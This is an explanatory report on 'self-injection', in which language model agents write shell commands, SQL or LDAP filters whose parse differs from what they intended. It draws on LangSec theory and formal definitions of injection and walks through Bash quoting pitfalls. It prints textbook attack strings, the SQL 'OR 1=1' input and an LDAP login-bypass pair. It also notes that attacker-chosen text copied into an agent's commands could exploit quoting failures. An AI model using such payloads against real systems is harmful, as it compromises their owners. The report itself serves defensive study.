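# Injection by language model agents that write commands, queries and markup

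## Strings, parsers and agents: the background

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses the next step of a task and carries it out by writing text for other software to execute. Agents edit files with shell commands, query databases in SQL (the standard language for database queries), build web pages in HTML and pass data around in JSON, a plain-text notation for nested records. In each case, a second program has to parse the text, or break it into its parts, before using it. Injection is the family of software faults in which that second program treats part of the text as an instruction when the writer meant it as data. An agent writes whole commands itself, and these can go wrong in the same way without an attacker, though most writing on injection assumes that an attacker planted the offending characters.

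### What an interpreter does with a string

A string is a sequence of characters and nothing more. An interpreter is a program that parses a string and acts on what it finds: a shell (the program behind a command line), say, or a database engine or a browser. Take this shell command:

`sort guests.txt > sorted.txt`

The shell first cuts the string into tokens, the words and symbols of its language. The four tokens here are `sort`, `guests.txt`, `>` and `sorted.txt`. (Language models also produce text in units called tokens, but those need not match the shell's.) The shell then applies a grammar, a set of rules for how tokens may combine. Under its rules, the first word names the program to run, `>` sends that program's output to the file named next, and any remaining words are arguments for the program. The result is a parse tree, the nested structure that a parser assigns to a string. This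 tree contains one command, with a name, one argument and one output file. The shell acts on the tree, so the writer's intent matters only to the extent that the tree reflects it.

Now suppose the file is named `guest list.txt`, and someone writes `sort guest list.txt > sorted.txt`. A space separates tokens, so the tree has two arguments, `guest` and `list.txt`. If no such files exist, `sort` stops with an error, but the shell has already emptied `sorted.txt`. If files with those names do exist, `sort` sorts their combined lines and reports no error. In both cases the shell parsed the string correctly, but the string did not describe what the writer wanted.

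### Unparsing and the round trip

Writing a command is parsing run backwards. The writer starts from a structure and needs a string that will produce it, and the name for this step is unparsing, or serializing. Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe (2015), in *Towards More Security in Data Exchange*, take over from earlier work a test of whether an unparser is correct. For every structure *x* in the language,

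parse(unparse(*x*)) = *x*

This is the round-trip condition. In the example, *x* is "run `sort` on the one file `guest list.txt`". Pasting the name between two fixed pieces of text gives a string that parses to something else, so the condition fails. Pasting gives the same string for one file with a space in its name as for two files, and no parser can recover both structures from one string. Quotation marks around the name would have made the two strings different.

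The earlier definitions assumed that the data inside *x* had already come through a parser and was therefore harmless. Hermerschmidt and colleagues drop that assumption. Their data may contain control tokens, which are characters with a function in the grammar, so the unparser must encode them and the parser must decode them. They had malicious data in mind, but the equation applies to harmless data too. One of their examples is the publisher O'Reilly. In SQL an apostrophe ends a quoted value, and an unparser that could not output one would exclude every O'Reilly book from the query.

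Few developers write unparsers. Most instead insert values into a template, a fixed string with a blank in it, because this works without a formal definition of the output language. In *LangSec revisited*, Erik Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, points out that such string concatenation is itself a form of unparsing, but one that uses no grammar. Poll also argues that programmers should avoid strings wherever a structured type will do, because a string is by definition unparsed data and the same string may end up in several different parsers.

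A language model that writes a command is in much the same position as the programmer with the template, and arguably a worse one. It outputs characters directly. Something like the tree *x* may exist inside the network, but there is no separate unparsing function that an engineer could test. The task, however, usually defines the intended structure well enough to check the command against it. For example, the user may have asked for one file when the command names two.

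### Language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is the research programme that treats these matters as one subject. It grew out of work on injection. Meredith Patterson built a defence against SQL injection using formal grammars in 2005, as a PhD student at the University of Iowa, and in 2009 Patterson and Len Sassaman began to work out the general theory. Sassaman died in July 2011, and the founding papers, written with Sergey Bratus, Anna Shubina and others, came out at the end of that year. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) holds that an implementation that does not recognize its input correctly is broken, whatever else it gets right. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues), written for working programmers, argues more bluntly that nobody can in practice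 secure a system whose valid inputs are hard to parse by simple means.

Both rest on the claim that input handling is language recognition. *The Tower of Babel*, the LangSec group's home page, gives the rule that all valid inputs to a program should be treated as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and the code that handles input as a recognizer, which accepts the strings in that set and rejects everything else. The recognizer also has to be powerful enough for the language. Formal language theory ranks languages by the kind of machine that can recognize them. The lowest rank, the regular languages, needs only a machine with a fixed amount of memory, which cannot check that brackets nested to any depth match up. Sassaman and colleagues found nesting rules of this kind in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, so they doubted that query filters built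 on the weaker machine would hold against a deliberate attack.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues reviewed the 47 numbered vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that 35 of them (74.5%) would not have arisen in a library designed on LangSec principles. By their account, OpenSSL failed mostly at reading its input, although one would have expected an encryption library to fail mostly at encryption. Their estimate is a hindsight judgement by advocates of the method, and it covers only one library.

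LangSec also drew attention to parser differentials, in which two programs read the same string as different structures. The standard example concerns X.509 certificates, the files a browser uses to check whom a website belongs to. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed how hard it is to validate the names in these certificates. If a name had a null character in the middle, the issuing authority's software could read the whole name while some browsers stopped at the null, and so accepted the certificate for a site the authority had never approved.

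Sassaman and colleagues describe the general case with an encoder *E* at the sender and a decoder *D* at the receiver. Communication fails for any message *M* where *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*. This is the failed round trip in different notation, and it also covers parser differentials, because if two receivers decode one string differently, at most one of them can have recovered *M*. Testing cannot always rule out such cases. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe the same language when the languages are deterministic context-free, a class that allows nesting but no ambiguity, but no algorithm can do this for context-free grammars in general.

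According to the same report, differences between implementations stay hidden in non-malicious exchanges, which is why people ignore them. That seems plausible for certificates, where an honest applicant has no reason to put a null character in a name. It is much less plausible for a command that carries a commit message, a paragraph of prose or another program, because ordinary text of that kind is full of apostrophes, dollar signs and line breaks. Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017) write in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* that their opponent is Machiavelli and not Murphy, meaning crafted data and not bad luck. Agents that write commands have to deal with bad luck too, even when there is no attacker.

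### Processing flaws and forwarding flaws

In 2018 Poll divided input flaws into processing flaws and forwarding flaws. In a processing flaw, the program that receives the input has a bug, typically in its parser. The classic example is the buffer overflow, where input that is too long is written into neighbouring memory. In a forwarding flaw, a front-end program passes input to a back-end service, which parses it correctly but in a way nobody intended. In SQL injection, for example, the database works normally when it runs the injected query, and the fault is in how the front end built that query.

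Injection therefore belongs with the forwarding flaws and needs different remedies. A perfect parser in the database would not prevent it, because the parser was not at fault. Checking input on arrival is not enough either. Bratus and colleagues explain that a recognizer there enforces the grammar of the incoming language, while the damage happens in the outgoing language, about which the recognizer has no information. They propose a separate component, an unparser with its own output grammar, as the only part of the program allowed to write output.

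Most LangSec work nonetheless concerns processing flaws, and Poll wrote the paper partly to correct the balance. Bratus likewise told Farrow (2020), in *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, that the code that creates outputs is as important as the code that handles inputs. In his lecture notes, *Secure Input Handling*, Poll (2024) contrasts buggy parsing with "unintended parsing" and mentions "forwarding" only as an earlier name for the latter. I think the newer term would suit agents better, except that the older one usefully indicates that there are two programs and that the fault lies in what passes between them.

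According to Poll, a designer who chooses a very powerful general interface, such as one that accepts any SQL query, makes the front end responsible for preventing injection through it. When an agent writes the query, the front end is the model and the software around it.

### How an agent acts

That surrounding software is called the harness. It gives the model the task and a list of tools, which are programs the model may call. If the model writes text containing a tool call, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then writes again, perhaps with another call, and the loop continues until the task is over. Von Hippel and Miyazono's *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* gives an example in which a model looks up the weather. The call is a piece of JSON that names the tool `get_weather` and supplies two inputs,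 a location (San Francisco) and a yes-or-no value set to include the forecast.

The model emits only text, so every action in this loop depends on at least one program parsing that text. For the weather call, the harness's JSON parser reads the location as one value however many spaces or commas it contains. A tool that runs shell commands involves at least two parsers. The JSON parser recovers the command as one string, and the shell then parses that string under a different grammar. If the command starts a program in another language, a third parser follows. The guest list with a space in its name would pass through the JSON parser intact, but the shell would split the name at the space.

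Max von Hippel, of the software company Benchify, and Evan Miyazono, of Atlas Computing, argued in 2025 that tool use and structured output in current AI systems are LangSec problems by nature. In structured output, a developer has the model answer in JSON or XML with a set structure so that a program can read it. They asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, to measure how common both are in its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls. The two groups hardly overlapped, so roughly half of all requests produced text meant for a parser.

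I would not rely on the exact numbers, because they come from one company's customers, and von Hippel and Miyazono give neither the number of requests nor the period. Their other evidence is a survey of five start-up founders, which they call anecdotal. Four of the founders used structured outputs, and one had written a parser for them. The figures do support the modest claim that text written by models for machines was already an ordinary part of commercial traffic.

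Their argument also has a gap in its treatment of accidental risks, those that come from a system's own mistakes. They list these alongside malicious risks, but the tool-use exploits they describe are attacks: SQL injection, sandbox escape and phishing. Their closest example of a failure without an attacker is a model's reply that does not match the format the developer asked for, which some programs silently turn into a record with missing values. They also knew of only one earlier study of language models from a LangSec point of view, and it did not cover tool use.

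The field has since taken up agents. Its twelfth workshop, in May 2026, included a paper by Hugo O'Connor on a language for messages between agents (LangSec, 2026). O'Connor keeps every message, even one that extends the language, within the deterministic context-free class, and uses a proof checker to confirm the safety rules for such extensions. This applies the LangSec programme directly, and it works because the designer can choose the language, which isn't possible when an agent has to use an existing shell or database.

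Even with no attacker and no bad intent, such an agent might write a string that an interpreter parses as something other than what the agent meant. This report calls that self-injection. There is little doubt that it can happen, since the guest list is a small case of it. It is much less clear how often agents do it in real work and whether better models will stop. If they don't, something between the model and the interpreter has to change. The change could be more careful escaping (rewriting characters so that the interpreter reads them as data), tools that take separate typed arguments instead of one command string, or a formal grammar that restricts what the model can write.

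## What makes a string an injection

The command that split `guest list.txt` in two did something its writer did not intend, but so does a command with a misspelt option, which few people would call an injection. Distinguishing the two requires a definition, and computer scientists have proposed several since 2006. They were thinking of web applications, where a programmer writes a template and a user later fills in the blank. An agent that writes the whole command does not fit this arrangement well, and applying the definitions to it shows which information is missing.

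### One unit of the parse tree

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition. It models a web application as a function that joins the programmer's constant strings to user inputs, which may have been filtered. In one example, an online shop looks up a customer's stored card numbers with a query template that ends in `cardtype=`, followed by the user's input. With the input `2`, the condition reads `uname='John' AND cardtype=2`. With the input `2 OR 1=1`, the condition is true of every row, and the shop lists everybody's cards. The shop escapes apostrophes, but this input contains none, because numbers in SQL need no quotation marks.

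In the first parse tree, one node covers only the text `2`. In the second, no node covers exactly `2 OR 1=1`, because SQL groups `AND` before `OR`. The `2` is grouped with the customer's name on one side of the `OR`, and `1=1` is on the other.

Su and Wassermann base their definition on this difference, using a set *U* of permitted grammar symbols. A grammar symbol is either a terminal, which is a token in the finished string, or a nonterminal, which names a larger unit, such as "condition", that the rules expand into tokens. A query is an injection attack if it parses and at least one piece of inserted text is not the complete expansion of a single symbol in *U*.

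Their tool, SQLCHECK, puts markers around each input and parses the finished query with a grammar that accepts marked text only where it forms a permitted unit. They ran it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attacks and let through all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. They had already proved that the method matches their definition, so the trial mostly tested the implementation and could not show that the definition was right.

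Two of their assumptions matter for agents. They assume that the constant parts of a query express what the programmer wanted, so a programmer who mistakenly writes a command to delete a table has not produced an injection. They also point out that a finished query doesn't show where its characters came from, which is why SQLCHECK needs the markers.

### Untrusted text used as code

In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti showed that this definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless queries. If an application writes `WHERE pin=` and adds whatever the user types, the input `exit()` forms one complete unit, a function call. The definition therefore allows it unless *U* excludes function calls, even though the database would run the function. Another application might ask for a file name and an extension and join them with a dot inside one quoted value, as in `filename='f.e'`.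 Neither input is a complete unit, so the definition counts this harmless query as an attack.

A stricter *U* would deal with `exit()`, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that an engineer could know which symbols to permit. The same symbol can be harmless in one place and not in another. For example, a whole number is data in a comparison but part of the instruction in the column type `CHAR(40)`.

Their own definition uses values, which are terms with nothing left to compute, such as `5`, `'abc'` or `TRUE`. A value is closed if it contains no variables, and a character counts as code if it cannot be part of any closed value. The definition also labels each character from an untrusted source as tainted, and the label stays with the character wherever the program copies it. An injection occurs exactly when the output contains a tainted character that is code. By this rule, `exit()` is an injection and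 `f.e` is not.

In the small version of SQL that Ray and Ligatti use, the spaces between tokens are also code. Applying the same rule to the shell, and treating the shell's words as values, would make the guest list an injection whenever its name comes from an untrusted source, because the space separates two words. It would count even if nobody planned it, since Ray and Ligatti leave intent out of their definition because they regard malice and expectation as subjective. They compare injection to a memory-safety violation, which is still a violation when a programmer commits it deliberately. Their definition therefore also counts ordinary use of phpMyAdmin as injection, even though the tool exists so that remote users can send queries to a database.

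The rule also misses some attacks. An attacker who inserts `TRUE` where a password should be may cause a type error, but the rule doesn't count this as injection because `TRUE` is only a value. *Defining Code and Noncode Injection Attacks*, by Cetin, Ray and Ligatti, later extended this work to such attacks.

A definition of injection probably has to refer to the programmer's intent. Buro and Mastroeni, in *Abstract Code Injection*, describe a music service that lets non-paying users add one copyrighted song a month. The service puts the number of the chosen song at the end of a list in its query, so a user who submits several numbers gets several songs. They also describe a document download site that puts users' numbers into a list of the same form, but whose programmer expects several numbers. A rule based only on the query and the inserted text must get one of the two cases wrong. If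 the music service began to allow two songs, the right answer would change again without any change in the grammar. Buro and Mastroeni therefore have the programmer specify which behaviour is safe.

### Possible and expected injections

Alata and Gimenez, in *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design* (2025), also bring intent back, but in a form that an algorithm can use. They represent it as a symbol of the grammar or a sequence of symbols. A template with one blank is a pair (*p*, *s*), the text before the blank and the text after it. For a language *L*, the possible injections are all the strings that produce a valid sentence when they fill the blank:

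*F* = {*w* : *pws* is in *L*}

If the developer's intent is ι, the expected injections are the strings that the grammar can derive from it:

*E* = {*w* : *w* is derivable from ι}

The template is intent-equivalent to ι if ι can fill the blank and *F* = *E*. "Injection" is a neutral term here because it includes ordinary input. Problems come from strings in *F* but not in *E*.

In the guest list command, *p* is `sort ` and *s* is ` > sorted.txt`. The intent is one word, so *E* contains only single words. *F* also contains `guest list.txt`, because the shell accepts any number of words in that position. The template is therefore not intent-equivalent to its intent.

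In Su and Wassermann's approach, if a program asks the user for the end of a comparison, such as `> 5`, the parse tree may have no single node for that text, and every use then counts as an attack. Alata and Gimenez allow a sequence of symbols, so they can state the intent as a comparison sign followed by a number.

Their main example is a login through LDAP, a protocol for searching directories such as a company's list of users. They chose it partly because its grammar is short. In their simplified version, a search filter *S* takes one of four forms:

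- `(s=s)` compares a field with a value, where `s` is any alphanumeric string.
- `(!S)` is true when the filter inside it is false.
- `(&L)` is true when every filter in the list *L* is true.
- `(|L)` is true when at least one filter in *L* is true.

A list *L* is one or more filters in a row. A login page might use this template, with underscores for the blanks:

`(&(uid=__)(passwd=__))`

The developer expects one string in each blank. With `foo` and `bar` in the blanks, the tree has a conjunction at the top and two comparisons beneath it, one for the name and one for the password.

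Suppose first that the password is fixed at `1234` and only the name is blank. *E* contains the alphanumeric strings. *F* contains those and also `foo)(loc=bar`, which produces

`(&(uid=foo)(loc=bar)(passwd=1234))`

This filter is valid but has three comparisons where the developer planned two, so *F* and *E* differ and the template is unsafe. The extra comparison does no harm here because it only narrows the search.

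With both blanks open, an injection is a pair of strings. The textbook attack puts `admin)(!(&(1=0` in the first blank and `text))` in the second:

`(&(uid=admin)(!(&(1=0)(passwd=text))))`

The innermost conjunction requires both `1=0` and `passwd=text`. No entry satisfies `1=0`, so the conjunction is false whatever the password, and the `!` in front makes it true. The only condition left is that the user name is `admin`, so the login succeeds without a password. The injection has moved the password comparison from its intended place directly under the top conjunction into a second conjunction inside a negation.

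The first half of the attack leaves two brackets open, and the second half has two extra closing brackets, so putting either half in its blank while the other blank holds a normal value would never produce a valid filter.

Accidental injection is less likely in LDAP than in a shell. A stray bracket in a person's name nearly always makes the LDAP filter invalid, so the name is outside *F* and the server returns an error. The shell accepts almost any sequence of words, which makes *F* very large, and a single harmless space is enough to cause an injection.

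### Safe templates and safe languages

Alata and Gimenez show how far an algorithm can determine in advance whether a template is safe, for each class of grammar. Their method puts special markers at both ends of every blank in the template. It then takes all the sentences of the language, with markers allowed anywhere, and keeps those that match the template. These sentences contain the possible injections in their place, and the last step compares them with the expected ones. An algorithm can always make that comparison for regular grammars. For deterministic context-free grammars, it can do so when the intent is a single symbol, but whether it can for every longer intent is still an open question.

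They also define a stronger property, intent-security. A grammar is intent-secure for an intent if every template the intent fits into is intent-equivalent to it. A developer using a language with such a grammar could not write an unsafe template for that intent. The table lists their results. LR(0) and LR(*k*) are classes of deterministic grammar whose strings a parser can read from left to right, with no look-ahead for LR(0) and *k* tokens of look-ahead for LR(*k*).

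| Grammar | Is this one template safe? | Is every template with one blank safe? | Is every template with more blanks safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite language | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Infinite, regular | decidable | never | never |
| Infinite, LR(0) | decidable | undecidable | never |
| Infinite, LR(*k*) | decidable if the intent is one symbol or only terminals | undecidable | never |
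| Infinite, context-free in general | undecidable unless the intent is only terminals | undecidable | never |

The results in the first column are fairly encouraging. The simplified LDAP grammar is LR(0), and Sassaman and colleagues report that PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite use LR grammars, so an algorithm can in principle check templates in these languages. The 2025 paper did not include an efficient one. At the LangSec workshop in May 2026, Alata and Gimenez presented JunId, an asymptotically optimal algorithm for matching a language against an incomplete sentence, such as a template. They verified their proofs with the Coq proof assistant.

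The "never" entries come from repetition. In an infinite regular language, every sufficiently long sentence contains a stretch that a writer can repeat any number of times and the sentence stays valid. If a blank falls on such a stretch, the user can repeat it. SQL conditions joined by `OR` and shell commands separated by semicolons both have this form. The same problem affects any richer language that contains an infinite regular language. With two blanks, nesting causes a similar problem, because the user can open a structure in one blank and close it in the other, as in the LDAP attack.

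These results are less serious than they look, because a language counts as insecure if it has even one unsafe template, and the intent in the proof may be any token, including a bracket or comma that no sensible developer would let a user fill in. Alata and Gimenez suggest that later work address a more useful question, whether popular languages are secure for data tokens such as strings and names.

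They also give patterns for designing a secure language. In the simplest one, every grammar rule has its own opening and closing delimiters, which appear nowhere else. The list `1, 2, 3, 4` then becomes `[1, [2, [3, <4>]]]`. Each extra item needs a bracket on either side of the rest of the list, and text in a single blank cannot supply both. A less strict pattern lets the rules share a closing delimiter, provided that no delimiter is empty. With the name filled in, the login filter becomes `(&[<{uid=foo}>{passwd=__}])`.

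Both patterns protect only one blank. They also fail if the language has comments that run to the end of the line, because inserted text can then hide the rest of the template. For several blanks, Alata and Gimenez use languages beyond the context-free class. For example, a message might include its own length, or contain more copies of itself than the template has blanks, so that a user could not change every copy to match. They consider the delimiter patterns too cumbersome for mainstream programming languages and recommend them for small special-purpose ones, which does not help an agent that must write for an existing shell.

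### When a model writes the whole string

Suppose an agent writes the whole command `sort guest list.txt > sorted.txt` in one pass. There is no record of where the template ends and the file name begins, and the intended parse tree, if there is one, exists only inside the model.

Su and Wassermann's definition does not help determine whether such a command is an injection. If the whole string counts as constant text, it contains no inserted input, so no command can be an injection. If the whole string counts as input, every valid command is a complete expansion of the grammar's topmost symbol, so either all of them pass or all of them fail, depending on whether *U* contains that symbol.

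Much the same happens with intent-equivalence. The template is empty on both sides of the blank, the intent is "any command", and *F* and *E* are both the whole language. The definition becomes useful again if someone separates the template from the blank after the command is written, and many tasks allow that. In a request to commit some changes with a given message, the message is the payload, the literal text that the command should carry unchanged. One can then treat the rest of the command as the template and check whether the text in the blank belongs to *E*, a check that Alata and Gimenez describe as easy.

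They conclude from their theorems that a developer's skill cannot be the only protection against injection. The theorems do not support the same conclusion about more capable models, because they do not rule out a skilled writer producing a correct command for a known value. A model has to be right only for the string it is given, and it can check that string for an apostrophe before choosing quotation marks, whereas a template has to be right for every string that might arrive. However, a programmer can check a template once and reuse it, while the model has to get the quoting right again with every command.

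Ray and Ligatti's definition is hard to apply to language models because it depends on taint. In an ordinary program, a monitoring tool can follow untrusted characters as the program copies them. A language model calculates each token from all the text before it, so if only direct copying spreads taint, nothing the model writes is tainted. Ray and Ligatti also define a broader version in which every calculation on data spreads taint. Under that version, one untrusted web page in the model's input taints every later command, and since every command contains code, every one is an injection. They discuss a similar problem in a toy program that reads one letter at a time and prints the same letter from a list in its own source code, so the output matches the input even though the program has copied nothing.

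Their third notion, code interference, needs no labels on the output. Interference occurs when two runs with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted inputs produce different code in the output. One could apply this test to a model if its random choices could be held fixed. But it would flag a great deal of useful work, because an agent is supposed to act on what it reads. For example, an agent that finds a full-disk error in a log should write a different command than if it had found a missing-file error. Ray and Ligatti concede that the test has the same problem in web applications, where it flags a program that adds a currency conversion at the user's request.

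The parts of an agent's command therefore carry no trust labels. *Diglossia*, by Son, Shmatikov and McKinley, describes a detector built on Ray and Ligatti's definition, and lists finding the tainted parts of a query and recognizing code as the two main problems. Poll recommends giving a program's own constants and users' text different types, so that the programming language keeps them apart, but a model's command arrives as one string of one type. A harness could guess the labels by searching the command for passages the model had recently read, though it would miss any that the model had escaped or shortened.

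Checking the round-trip condition requires only comparing the intended structure *x* with what the parser recovers. The condition does not depend on a label, a boundary or an attacker. In the encoder-and-decoder version by Sassaman and colleagues, a failed round trip can make the receiver do something the sender did not anticipate, which an attacker could exploit.

The condition is also stricter than intent-equivalence. Suppose the payload is `costs $5` and the model puts it in double quotation marks. The shell reads one word, as intended, so the text belongs to *E*. But inside double quotation marks the shell treats `$5` as a variable, which is usually empty, so the price disappears. The command therefore fails the round trip, although it would pass a test of structure alone.

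The condition rightly excludes other kinds of mistake. If a model decides to delete the wrong table and writes correct SQL to do it, the database recovers the tree the model intended, and the fault is in the decision. If a model misunderstands an option, the parser still recovers the right tree, but the program does something unexpected with it. Sassaman and colleagues remark that in human conversation it is hard to tell a garbled message from a wrong expectation about the listener. With programs one can often tell, because their behaviour can be analysed formally. An agent that someone has persuaded to pursue a harmful goal can also pass the round trip.

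Obtaining *x* is difficult. An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by giving the model an exact payload and comparing it, byte for byte, with what the receiving program gets. In everyday work, a request may specify the exact text of a message but not the rest of the command. The test then covers only the message, where most of the problems probably occur.

### A bug or a security flaw

Someone might accept all this and still object to the word "injection", because established definitions involve an attacker or an untrusted source. *Injection Theory*, a page from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), describes injection as an attacker's attempt to change the meaning of a command by sending data. Su and Wassermann define an attack, and Ray and Ligatti require an untrusted source. There is good reason for this, since an adversary will search for the one input in a million that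 makes a program fail, while accidental errors involve no such search. An agent that garbles an apostrophe in its own prose resembles a programmer who forgets a quotation mark. Someone notices the error and fixes it, and treating it as a security matter would bring in defences built for a different problem.

The objection holds for many commands. If the model or its user wrote the payload, nobody is looking for a string that breaks the command. The seriousness of the problem then depends on how often such commands fail and how much damage they do, which have to be measured.

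The damage, however, does not depend on anyone's intent. An interpreter acts on the parse tree it recovers from the string, using the agent's permissions, so an accidental deletion removes the same files as a malicious one. Training a model to have better aims would therefore not prevent self-injection, because bad aims do not cause it.

Agents also handle a lot of text that other people wrote. An agent fixing a bug may copy the issue's title into a commit message, and another may save a paragraph from a web page or rename files that a stranger named. If an agent's quoting fails on an ordinary apostrophe, it may also fail on a string that an attacker chose to exploit that failure, and the attacker would not have to persuade the model of anything. The bug is then a vulnerability, even under definitions that require an attacker.

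Ray and Ligatti proved that, in their small version of SQL, any application that always copies some untrusted input unchanged into a query is open to code injection. The theorem does not quite cover a model, because a model can look at the text and adapt its quoting, but there is a similar risk when it doesn't. Su and Wassermann also note that an attacker's text can stay in a database until a program puts it into a later query. The same could happen with a file that an agent saved earlier.

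Some security engineers already disregard the source of an input. Poll's lecture notes cite the "Rule of Two" from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, which says that code should never combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. An input counts as untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source or has a non-trivial grammar, so shell commands and SQL queries would qualify whatever their source. The precedent is only partial, because the inclusion of unsafe programming languages suggests that the rule is meant for bugs in the code that reads the input, and in self-injection the interpreter reads the input correctly. For an agent, whether a quoting error is a bug or a vulnerability depends mainly on whose text is in the command, which can change from one command to the next.

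## How an agent's shell command comes to mean something else

A commit message makes a good payload to follow through a shell, because its writer wants every character kept and no part of it should run. Suppose an agent has corrected a spelling mistake in a file named `build.yml` and now has to record the change in Git, the program that keeps a project's history. It writes this command:

```
git commit -m "Fix typo in `build.yml`"
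```

The `-m` option marks the next argument as the commit message, and the backticks set off the file name as code. Git records the message "Fix typo in", without the file name, and reports success.

### From string to effect

The shell here is Bash, the usual one on Linux. It splits a command into tokens, parses them, and then performs expansions, according to *Shell Operation*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. An expansion replaces part of a command with something else, such as a variable's name with its value.

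The first two stages go as the agent intended. Double quotation marks stop spaces from separating words, so Bash finds four words: `git`, `commit`, `-m` and the message. The expansions come next, in an order that GNU's *Shell Expansions* sets out:

1. Brace expansion turns `{a,b}.txt` into two words, `a.txt` and `b.txt`.
2. Bash then works from left to right through tildes (which stand for a home directory), variables, arithmetic and command substitutions.
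3. Word splitting cuts the results of unquoted expansions at spaces and line breaks.
4. Filename expansion, or globbing, replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of the files that match it.
5. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks that the writer typed.

The message goes wrong at the second step. GNU's *Double Quotes* explains that double quotation marks preserve everything between them except the dollar sign, the backtick, the backslash and, in some settings, the exclamation mark. Backticks are the older notation for command substitution, and `$(...)` is the newer one. The Bash Reference Manual's *Command Substitution* page explains that, with either notation, Bash runs the enclosed text as a command and replaces the whole expression with the output. Normally no command named `build.yml` exists, so Bash prints an error and substitutes nothing.

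When a command substitution is inside double quotation marks, Bash doesn't split the result into words or look for matching file names, as GNU's *Command Substitution* notes. Git therefore gets a single, valid message with its end missing, saves the commit and returns the exit code for success. The error about `build.yml` appears in the output, but an agent that checks only the exit code will miss it.

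The agent intended to run one command with fixed text as its last argument, but Bash parsed that argument as containing a second command. This happened even though Bash and Git both worked as documented, which makes it a forwarding flaw in Poll's sense.

Losing a file name is a mild result. If the backticks enclose `date`, a program that prints the date, the shell runs it and puts today's date in the message. One test task in *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of shell commands written by models, uses `date` this way. If a message explained that a project no longer needs `make build`, with the command in backticks, the shell would start a build.

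Bash finishes parsing a command before it inserts the output of a substitution, so a semicolon in that output cannot start a new command, and Bash does not remove any quotation marks in it. If the substitution is unquoted, Bash can still split the output into several words or replace parts of it with matching file names. Characters that the agent types directly into the command go through every stage, so pasting a paragraph into a command is riskier than having Bash read the same paragraph from a variable.

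Single quotation marks would have kept this message intact, because Bash changes nothing between them. But they cannot enclose an apostrophe. If the message began with "Don't", the quoted text would end after "Don", leaving the backticks unquoted. The agent could instead keep the double quotation marks and put a backslash before each backtick.

### Markdown in the shell

Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting that marks code with backticks. Language models write much of their prose in it, as do programmers on GitHub, the largest site for shared code. Messages about software are full of backticks because they constantly mention files, functions and commands, and the enclosed text is often the name of something that can run. Markdown and the shell use backticks differently by historical accident, but the conflict arises in the most ordinary part of a coding agent's work.

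People make the same mistake. Eren's *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages* (2023) traces a commit-message problem to a function name in backticks. Maxson Engineering Notes' *zSH Backtick Execution* describes a message that named `build.yml`, as in the example above, but in Zsh, another common shell. People can easily avoid the problem by omitting the `-m` option, which makes Git open a text editor, so the message never passes through the shell. Agents usually work without an interactive editor, so they tend to put the whole message on the command line, and their messages can run to several paragraphs.

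re-cinq's *Secure CLI patterns*, a guide for an agent tool, gives the same warning about text copied from issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), where the shell would treat any code marks as commands.

### File names, heredocs and patterns

A backtick can change a command's meaning during expansion. Other characters can change it earlier, when Bash splits the command into words, or later, when the program Bash starts parses its arguments.

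A file name can be misinterpreted by Bash or by the program that Bash runs. Bash splits `guest list.txt` into two arguments at the space unless the name is quoted. Quoting does not help with a file named `-n`. If the command `cat "-n"` is meant to print that file, Bash passes the name to `cat` as one argument, but `cat` treats arguments that begin with a dash as options. It interprets `-n` as its option for numbering lines and never opens the file. Many programs accept `--` to mean that no more options follow. The Linux Documentation Project's *Command Substitution* chapter uses it for this reason in an example that handles a list of files.

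A command with an unquoted filename pattern can pass a test in one folder and give a wrong answer in another. An agent that writes `find . -name *.txt` probably means to search a folder and all its subfolders for text files. If the top folder contains no text files, Bash by default passes the pattern to `find` unchanged, and the search works. If its only text file is `notes.txt`, Bash replaces the pattern with that name before `find` starts, and the search misses every text file with a different name.

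A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, and some of its special characters are also special to the shell. *Quoting*, a chapter of a guide to Bash, gives the example `grep '[Ff]irst' *.txt`, which searches text files for "first" with or without a capital. The quotation marks stop the shell from interpreting the square brackets, so `grep` receives them unchanged. Without the quotation marks, the guide's example still works in Bash but not in tcsh, another shell. Quoting does not stop `grep` from interpreting special characters, however. If an agent searches for the number 3.14 with `grep '3.14'`, Bash passes the text on intact, but `grep` also finds 3514 because a dot in a regular expression matches any character.

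The output of a command can also mislead an agent. In *Language-agnostic Injection Detection*, Hermerschmidt, Straub and Piskachev create two directories, one with a line break in its name, and count them with `ls | wc -l`. `ls` lists one name per line and `wc -l` counts lines, so the result is three instead of two.

For longer text, agents often use a heredoc, Bash's notation for giving a program several lines of input. The command names a delimiter, often `EOF`, and Bash takes the following lines as text until it reaches a line containing only that word. According to GNU's manual page on redirection, the lines stay as they are if the delimiter is quoted where it first appears, as in `<<'EOF'`. Without the quotation marks, Bash performs variable expansion, arithmetic and command substitution on every line. The guide from re-cinq shows a pull-request description in which the shell replaces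 `$HOME` with the user's home directory because the delimiter is unquoted.

Even a quoted heredoc fails if the text contains a line that matches the heredoc's delimiter. An agent might use a heredoc ending in `EOF` to save an installation script that itself contains a heredoc ending in `EOF`. The outer heredoc then stops at the inner `EOF`, so Bash saves only the lines before it and immediately runs the rest as commands.

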